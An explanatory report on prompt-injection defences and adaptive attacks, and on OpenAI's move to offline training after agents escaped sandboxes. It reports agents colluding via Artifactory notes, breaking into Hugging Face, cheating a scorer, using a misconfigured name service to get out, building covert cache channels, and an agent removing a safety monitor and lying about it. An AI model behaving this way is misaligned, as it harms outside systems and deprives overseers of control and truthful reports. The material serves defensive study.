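The network rules allow Codex to connect to expected addresses, but they block others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return copies of pages stored by OpenAI, so reading a result doesn't send a request to an attacker's server. This matters because an agent can leak data by opening a web address with the data written into it. A stored page can still contain a planted instruction.

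Rules about addresses are less useful when one address serves both private and public purposes. A company that lets agents contact GitHub to work on its private code may also let them create a public repository there, as the agents in the screenshot leaks did. OpenAI's sample settings automatically allow every address that ends in openai.com. If any of those sites let an agent post text where outsiders could read it, an attacker could use it to collect stolen data.

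OpenAI also sorts commands by risk. In its examples, Codex may view proposed code changes and read a computing cluster's logs without approval, since these commands alter nothing. But a proposed change to a public project can contain a stranger's comment, so viewing it may expose the agent to a prompt injection even though the command is harmless to the server. The stricter rules on later actions then have to stop the agent from carrying out the injected instructions.

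People would quickly tire of approving every action, so OpenAI gives much of that work to a second agent, which receives the planned action and some recent context. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that sessions with this automatic review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Most actions run inside the sandbox without approval, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the rest. Sessions in this mode now account for most of the tokens OpenAI itself uses in the Codex desktop app.

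The 99% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests were dangerous. If almost all were harmless, a good reviewer would produce the same figure. OpenAI says the reviewer also did well in tests with dangerous actions. However, the context it reads may include the text that misled the first agent, so one planted comment could mislead both. Showing the reviewer only the user's request and the proposed action would reduce this risk, but it would also give the reviewer less information about why the agent proposed the action.

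Finally, OpenAI logs users' requests, approvals, tool results and blocked connections. An ordinary security log might record that Codex opened a file and contacted a server. The agent's own log also includes the engineer's request, so an investigator could see, for example, that the engineer asked it to fix a date and never mentioned the server. Another AI agent examines these logs first and passes its analysis to the security team. Logs help most against slow attacks, because an agent can send a small file before anyone reads an alert.

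### Training and filters against attackers who adapt

OpenAI's limits reduce the harm a hijacked agent can do. Developers also try to prevent hijacking by training models to resist planted instructions and adding filters that scan for them. Both measures can do very well in tests that reuse old attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, studied how such defences perform against attackers who adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They took 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers. For each one they chose a suitable method of attack. A program typically wrote many versions of an attack, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next set. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences by hand. These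 are the results for several of the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
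| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to flag attacks | not given | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Many successful attacks looked like routine business. In one, the attacker told the agent that company policy required it to delete a tracking file whenever it moved a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch this would also block many genuine office messages. In another attack, the attacker presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. This defeated prompt sandwiching because the agent treated the attacker's task as part of helping the user.

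The tests favoured the attackers in some ways. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the filters received the filter's confidence score after each try. Someone who plants a comment for a company's internal agent normally gets no such feedback. But Codex and Claude Code are on sale, so an attacker can practise on a private copy and plant only a comment that works there, though the company's own settings may still defeat it. Nasr and colleagues think filters are still worth having because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

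NIST describes a similar result with an older model. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but it failed far more often when CAISI's testers wrote new attacks for it.

Developers have since made training more demanding. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed list of attacks doesn't generalise, and that the only training known to give meaningful protection creates new attacks as the model learns. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an approach closer to this, in which an automated attacker improves through self-play and the attacks it finds help make other models more robust. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was trained against GPT-Red, though, this is a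 weaker test of its robustness than attacks by independent testers would be.

### What the latest success rates mean

Developers publish many of these results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The security company Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that gives an attacker several attempts at each task. The figures below are the share of cases in which the attacker hijacked the model within 15 attempts. The July 2026 figures come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the December figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

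| Model | Reported | Hijacked within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | 43.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, open weights) | December | 94.3% |

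The July and December figures may come from different versions of the benchmark, so the small gap between Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon means little. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models on Gray Swan's benchmark but the strongest in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, where it failed 2.94% of the time compared with 3.77% for Sol. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol failed to resist 2.87% of indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

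Even a failure rate of a few per cent matters, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker could make those attempts by posting 100 different comments. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1%, the developer would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

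Real attempts are not independent, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides figures to check this. One strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, and the same calculation can be used to predict the success rate over a longer series of attempts.

| Attempts | Predicted if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
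| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The calculation predicts too many successes over a long series of attacks, probably because some kinds of attack almost always fail against the model while others succeed easily. This is only slightly reassuring for a developer, because an attacker who finds a task on which the agent is weak can concentrate on it and reuse successful text wherever similar agents will read it.

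The agent's setting also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. With Anthropic's extra safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts. A company that tested its agent only in a coding environment would underestimate the risk of letting it use a browser.

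Browser results have improved greatly since then. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios that used Anthropic's own software. But if the true success rate of attacks were 2.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none succeed in 129 independent scenarios, so the result doesn't rule out a rate of one or two per cent. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Schneier, a security expert, agrees that nobody can prevent it in general, but accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases.

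Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warned in December that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Coding agents routinely read text that looks like this, so a filter that flagged it would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

### CaMeL and other designs that restrict untrusted text

A different kind of defence assumes that planted text will sometimes mislead the model and restricts what can happen when it does. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) welcomed it as an important advance because it doesn't rely on AI models to police themselves. CaMeL builds on a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023.

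Suppose an engineer asks an agent to summarise a bug report and email the summary to a colleague, Maya. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model sees the engineer's request and a description of the available tools, but not the bug report. It writes a short program that opens the report, asks for a summary and emails the summary to Maya.
2. CaMeL's own software runs the program. It fetches the report and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
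3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the report and writes the summary. This model has no tools, so it can't email anyone, whatever a comment in the report tells it to do.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every action, it checks that record against the company's rules, which might forbid sending private data to anyone outside the company.

A planted comment can still spoil the summary, perhaps by making the quarantined model leave out the most serious bug. If the program already contains a choice between two actions, the comment may also affect which one the agent takes. But the comment can't add a new action, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the report was opened.

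The protection makes agents less capable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialised ones. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points. This is partly because the privileged model has to write the whole program without seeing any results, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a file and then decide what to do. Stronger models seem to plan better, so the loss may keep shrinking.

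In a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so for that model the test shows no security benefit to offset the loss in completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attacks were probably too easy for GPT-5.5, since attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark had hijacked it in 20.8% of cases within 15 attempts. The argument for CaMeL depends on how well it stops attack methods that nobody has tested yet.

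CaMeL also has a weakness when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a main agent to send a colleague a summary. A database agent fetched the records, and the main agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as if it came from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The attack worked even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules.

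Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately between agents and have software reject any instruction that contains data from a tool. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts on each of the five models, and the change lowered scores on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. Developers who let agents delegate work would need this protection, since using CaMeL on each agent alone leaves the gap open.

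CaMeL's software could also contain errors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the privileged model writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, a language whose features make it hard to guarantee where data can flow, and suggests designing a simpler language. It also explains what CaMeL adds to a sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, a hijacked agent can send secrets in a message that looks normal, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from. OpenAI's published controls for Codex mostly resemble the sandbox. They limit what the agent may do, but OpenAI's account of them does not describe tracking which instructions came from strangers.

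Coding is probably among the hardest jobs to fit into CaMeL, because an agent usually has to read a program before it can know what to change. A developer can use simpler designs for some of the related work. In one that Willison describes, a separate agent reads each file and can only answer yes or no when asked if the file is relevant. At that stage, an instruction planted in a file can change only the answer for that file, though a later agent still has to read the files marked relevant. Microsoft has developed another design, FIDES, which tracks the flow of information to block indirect injection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

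A developer could apply the same principle by dividing the work between two coding agents. The first would read public tickets in a sandbox with no keys and no access to the cluster, and would choose a bug category and the affected file from fixed lists. The second would hold the keys and have access to private code, but would receive only those choices, so a stranger could no longer give it instructions through a comment. The second agent would miss useful details from the tickets, and engineers would have to read the difficult ones themselves.

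## OpenAI's move to train its models offline

A model in training needs tighter confinement than the finished model in a coding agent, because it runs code and uses tools before its safety training is complete. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was training its most advanced models without access to the live internet. By then its models had reached the internet without permission several times, and in July they had used it to break into Hugging Face.

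### Keeping attackers out and models in

Developers teach agents to use tools partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at each task. The tasks require real tools, so OpenAI gave each agent a temporary computer with a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. The model then writes and runs far more code than people could review.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in training needs different handling from one that customers use, because its safety training may be unfinished and engineers deliberately test it under difficult conditions. When they measure its hacking ability, they also switch off the filters that would block a customer's request, since these would hide what it can do.

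Isolation has to keep attackers out of this environment and keep the model's actions inside it. OpenAI's older defences mostly served the first purpose. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, described how OpenAI came to require approval for outside connections in 2025, amid fears of spying by Chinese rivals. Many of the barriers that stop a spy from getting in don't stop a model, because it starts inside with a working computer and permission to run what it writes.

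A model that escapes its environment can also make it easier for attackers to enter the company's systems. During the July incident, agents took control of one of OpenAI's clusters and set up connections that may have exposed part of its internal systems to traffic from the internet.

### The package service that agents used to get out

Many of OpenAI's training and test environments had no internet access, but the agents in them still needed software packages. OpenAI therefore gave the agents access to its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores packages and downloads new ones from public registries on the internet.

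On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory but failed, leaving a file there in the process. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using a login that OpenAI had given to many of them. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes.

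Training probably encouraged this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence of this in one training run, where agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it, and earned a high score because the scoring program could not detect the copying.

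Staff saw several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June an alarm led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator powers over it. They took it offline, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaw. The tests restarted on 7 July, and a day later agents used another flaw to get back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not realise that the agents' messages mattered. Evidently, what colleagues had seen in May and June had not reached the leaders in a form they could use.

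Two weeks before the escape, an OpenAI engineer gave a public talk on how the company prevented almost exactly this kind of incident, according to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*.

The evaluation that led to the attack was ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold solutions, found logins that its users had accidentally made public, and used them together with previously unknown flaws in its systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

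The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the secret string by cheating. They kept looking for a proper solution because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found the string, but OpenAI's version did not.

Some of the messages worked like prompt injections, although no outside attacker wrote them. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

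Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked four other services. OpenAI's technical report describes an attack on only one other service, and the use of exposed logins elsewhere, so the two may define hacking differently. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

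### The August controls and the September escape

OpenAI first stopped the evaluation and cut the research environment's outgoing connections. It required every workload there to run inside a virtual machine, removed Artifactory, and locked away the weights of the model most responsible. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced longer-term changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It now required stronger isolation for code written by a model. It also redesigned its network so that breaking into one service would not give an agent access to the internet.

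The third change was to monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they were not running on the evaluations that went wrong. Under the new system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other models, which examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

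OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the July activity to them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test is useful but easy to pass, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

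Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes a harder test on 20 September, when an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to open search engines directly and failed. It then discovered that the environment's name-resolution service, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other, was misconfigured and forwarded its requests to the outside world. The agent used the service to send questions to a public chatbot.

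The monitors caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic system that should have stopped the run failed, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. If the alert was in the most serious category, that delay was about five times as long as OpenAI's rule allowed.

A delay of that length endangers research secrets more than model weights. An agent that could send out one kilobyte a second through such a gap would send 0.9 megabytes in 15 minutes and nine megabytes in two and a half hours, about as much as a transcript of 160 hours of meetings. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take more than 30 years to send. The agent in September was only looking for an answer, and OpenAI has not said that it sent out anything secret.

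OpenAI blocked the route in two independent places, restricted which addresses the service may look up, and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

### The layers of the offline design

Accounts differ on when OpenAI began training its models offline. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) presents the policy as a result of tests that OpenAI ran on its defences. But ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says the September model found a way out of an "offline world" that already existed. By that account, the tests strengthened an existing design, and the September escape was more a failure of offline training than a reason to begin it.

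OpenAI described the design on 23 October and summarised it on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The design has layers of protection, from the program an agent starts to the edge of the cluster. Incidents or tests have exposed a weakness in each kind of protection.

| Layer | What it does | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted container | Limits what a program can do on the machine where it runs | In July, agents gained full control of the machine around their sandbox |
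| Lightweight virtual machine | Separates the agent's simulated computer from the physical one | Test agents escaped by combining several flaws |
| Identity checks | Give each workload only its own permissions | Before July, many workloads shared one login |
| Network segmentation and traffic filters | Divide the network and block unapproved connections | Test agents moved between systems; in September, a wrong setting let requests out |
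| Cluster perimeter | Cuts the whole cluster off from the live internet | Some supporting services still need outside connections |
| Automatic stop | Halts a run when monitors detect dangerous activity | It failed on 20 September |

The failure of one layer should not cause another to fail. In July, an agent that had escaped its sandbox got around a network block through Artifactory. Under the new design, a supporting service that an agent takes over should face its own block, and neither the agent nor the service should be able to change the network's rules.

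Within these barriers, agents practise on a large, indexed collection of saved web pages and on simulated applications. They keep their browsers and coding tools, but may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that many recent models have to browse and use apps for customers, so OpenAI can't leave these skills out of training. OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said which improvements would be enough.

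The cluster still has some links to the outside. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says they are used to measure how runs are going, keep logs and check logins. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing depends on these links. Monitoring therefore conflicts with isolation, because staff need information from the cluster to supervise a model, and every connection that carries that information out is also a possible route out for the model.

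The policy also covers only "most" evaluations. Some tests are less realistic offline, since a human hacker would look things up and download tools. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute allowed live internet access in a test that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, the institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. A developer that trains offline therefore still depends on outside testers to contain its models.

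### Testing the barriers with OpenAI's own agents

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its strongest hacking models attack the design. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* lists their three goals: reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents OpenAI had isolated them from. In some tests, OpenAI assumed the inner layers had already failed, so the agent started outside its sandbox, beyond the monitors and in full control of its host machine, and had to reach the internet.

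The agents worked on separate copies of OpenAI's research systems. They had the source code, the configuration and documents about possible weaknesses, which an ordinary attacker would not have. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. For comparison, the largest model in the 250-document poisoning experiment trained on 260 billion tokens.

Most worryingly, OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost every supporting service that the company had kept connected, and these flaws gave the agents limited internet access. The agents also found combinations of flaws that let them escape virtual machines, and configuration mistakes that let them move between systems.

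Another group of flaws let agents communicate secretly. Two virtual machines on the same physical computer share its processor and storage. An agent on one machine can encode a message by making a shared part faster or slower to use, and an agent on the other can read it by measuring the delays. Blocking network traffic can't stop this because the message never crosses the network. Agents used this method to exchange made-up secrets that OpenAI had given them.

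The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* overstates the result when it says that agents discovered this technique on their own. Human researchers had demonstrated a similar channel between cloud machines in 2017. OpenAI also asked the agents to communicate, and in most of the tests of hidden channels it either pointed them to the channel or supplied a method. The tests therefore show what the agents can do on request, but provide little evidence of whether they would try it unprompted. Most of the channels were slow, and exchanging messages doesn't give two agents access to the internet. But events in July showed how much more agents can do when they share discoveries, so OpenAI added checks for attempts to coordinate.

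OpenAI also installed patches, tightened network limits and told suppliers about the flaws. It sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and software that runs containers and virtual machines. Diario TI notes that the public notice for one of these flaws dates from February 2026. Work on some of the fixes must therefore have begun months before the September pause.

OpenAI's agents found a flaw that affected far more than OpenAI. An attacker could take over some systems by sending them specially made data compressed with Brotli, a widely used Google program. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, programmers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's forum had been vulnerable to Hacktron for much the same reason.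 Brotli's maintainers published corrected versions on 21 October.

OpenAI concluded that its agents found no route to the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. That conclusion still allows for hidden routes that are hard to use and easy routes that the monitors would notice. A monitored route is acceptable only if someone closes it in time, and in September closing one took two and a half hours. OpenAI says it has since reviewed its automatic stop.

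The agents also found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This could mean that few remained, or only that these models had found most of what they could. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today. It has set aside computing power for continuous testing and now uses the results to help decide whether a new training run may go ahead.

Continuous testing also matters because settings change whenever engineers alter a system, and a wrong setting caused the September escape. But agents that attack a specially built copy of the environment may miss a mistake that exists only in the real one. OpenAI could reduce this risk by comparing the copy with the real environment before each test, or by running safe checks on the real environment.

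### What outsiders can confirm

The Brotli flaw is the best-documented part of OpenAI's account. The maintainers of Node.js, a popular web program that includes Brotli, rated it highly serious and credited OpenAI's researchers. A day after the corrected versions came out, the security company Imperva reported that it had used the flaw to run code on an unpatched system. Public records also support OpenAI's account of some of the other repairs.

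Outsiders cannot confirm how well the whole design works, because the descriptions of the layers, the test results and the timing of the September alert all come from OpenAI. Its account is believable partly because it includes embarrassing details, such as the automatic stop that failed, but OpenAI could still be wrong about how safe its systems are now.

Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, have had some access to investigate the agents' behaviour in the July incident and, earlier in the year, to run a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported that the pilot review had found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Production safeguards protect the models that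 people use, so OpenAI's assurance may not cover every system it uses for research.

Doubts about monitoring matter because the design depends on it wherever the barriers are incomplete. The Vanguard USA, citing The Verge, describes another case from October in which a GPT-6 Astra agent doing internal coding work removed a safety monitor and then lied about it. OpenAI could protect the monitors by running them on machines that no agent can change, but the monitors would still need a connection to the agent to watch it.

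### Anthropic's restrictions

InfoCom reports that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, which would put the start around 9 October. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which its models took unapproved actions on other organisations' systems.

The scope of Anthropic's change is less clear. TechCentral.ie describes it as an end to live web access in internal evaluations, while InfoCom refers more broadly to the company's newest models. If TechCentral.ie is right, OpenAI's policy is stricter about training, since it bars live access in all training of its most advanced models. On that reading, Anthropic's may be stricter about evaluation, since OpenAI still allows some exceptions. Anthropic later reported a six-week delay to training, which is longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined. But the delay also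 served to protect model weights from spies, so it is a poor measure of how much time Anthropic spent on containing its models.

### What isolation costs

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days, roughly a third of the time between 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and 1 October. Some research continued, with smaller runs in August. Other work waited much longer than the pauses themselves, because engineers had to move each project to the new environment separately. OpenAI gave priority to safety research and described the total cost and delays as great.

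OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to generate text and actions. It adds less than 20% to the computing for a training run, because the run also uses computing to adjust the weights. If generation took 60% of a run's computing, monitoring would add 12% to the total, and a run that used to take 100 days would take 112 on the same chips. OpenAI cautions that the amount of computing needed for monitoring varies widely between kinds of work.

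The engineering is difficult because training environments are numerous and keep changing. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose job the company had confirmed, wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, alter and test them, and that they need many different tools and resources. The engineer complained that almost every post about sandboxes drew five to ten replies telling OpenAI to just unplug its models. A month later, OpenAI did much of what those people wanted, but only after building a substitute for the web.

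Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has doubts about going further and physically disconnecting data centres. He told Fortune that a company that did this would in effect have to move its research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the gain in security would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

His first point is a good argument against complete disconnection, but it applies much less to OpenAI's design, which keeps the connections needed to run and observe experiments. Keeping them requires the supporting services in which OpenAI's agents found so many flaws. Full disconnection would remove the routes through those services, and the draft SL5 standard accepts the drawbacks of disconnection for the most dangerous models.

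His second point applies to both designs. Much of the benefit of containing a model goes to outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has told about unauthorised activity by its agents. The developer bears almost all of the cost, while its rivals can keep training. A company can expect to recover some of its spending on weight security by keeping its lead, but it recovers less of what it spends to protect other people's servers. The case for a common rule is therefore stronger for containment than for theft.

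### Poison and planted instructions in a stored web

The stored web changes how outsiders can attack a model during reinforcement learning. It makes little difference to the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because developers already collected that text in advance. The new policy would neither help nor hinder an attacker who planted 250 documents in that text.

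An agent that browses the live web is easier to attack than one that reads saved pages. The owner of a live page can show harmless text to a developer's filter and different text to the agent an hour later. A saved page stays the same, so OpenAI can check it with slow and expensive methods and know that every agent will see the version it checked. An instruction to send data to an attacker's server should also fail, because the agent can't reach the server. The attacker also can't watch how the agent reacts and adjust the wording in response, the method researchers used to break most of the published defences against prompt injection.

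The disadvantage is that anything the check misses stays in the collection. If agents opened 100 million saved pages during a training run, and one planted page on a popular subject accounted for one visit in 10,000, they would read it 10,000 times. On the live web, the site's owner might have deleted it within days. If OpenAI used the same collection for several models, each of them would be exposed to the page.

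The scoring would determine whether those visits did any harm. If the planted text distracted an agent and made it fail its task, the low score would discourage the model from obeying such text. OpenAI could add harmless planted instructions of its own for practice. But if an agent could obey the instruction and still complete its task, the high score might reinforce both behaviors. In the experiments where 200 poisoned tasks planted a backdoor, the attacker designed the tasks so that the harmful answer earned the reward. Someone who controls only a web page has much less influence, and nobody has shown that it is enough to plant a backdoor.

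A stored copy of the web also makes it easier to clean up after data poisoning. If OpenAI discovers a planted page, it can search its logs for every agent that opened the page, delete the page from the collection and, if necessary, return to a model checkpoint saved before the first visit. With the live web, OpenAI might not know what the page contained when an agent read it.

Missing pages may be the larger problem. The agent in May began probing Artifactory because it could not open the files its task required, and the agent in September looked for a way out when its search tool found nothing useful. Any saved copy of the web is incomplete, so the answers to some tasks will exist only outside it. OpenAI is expanding the scoring programs that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It could also check that each task can be solved with the stored collection before an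 agent attempts it, but some impossible tasks will still get through because so many researchers are constantly changing the tasks.
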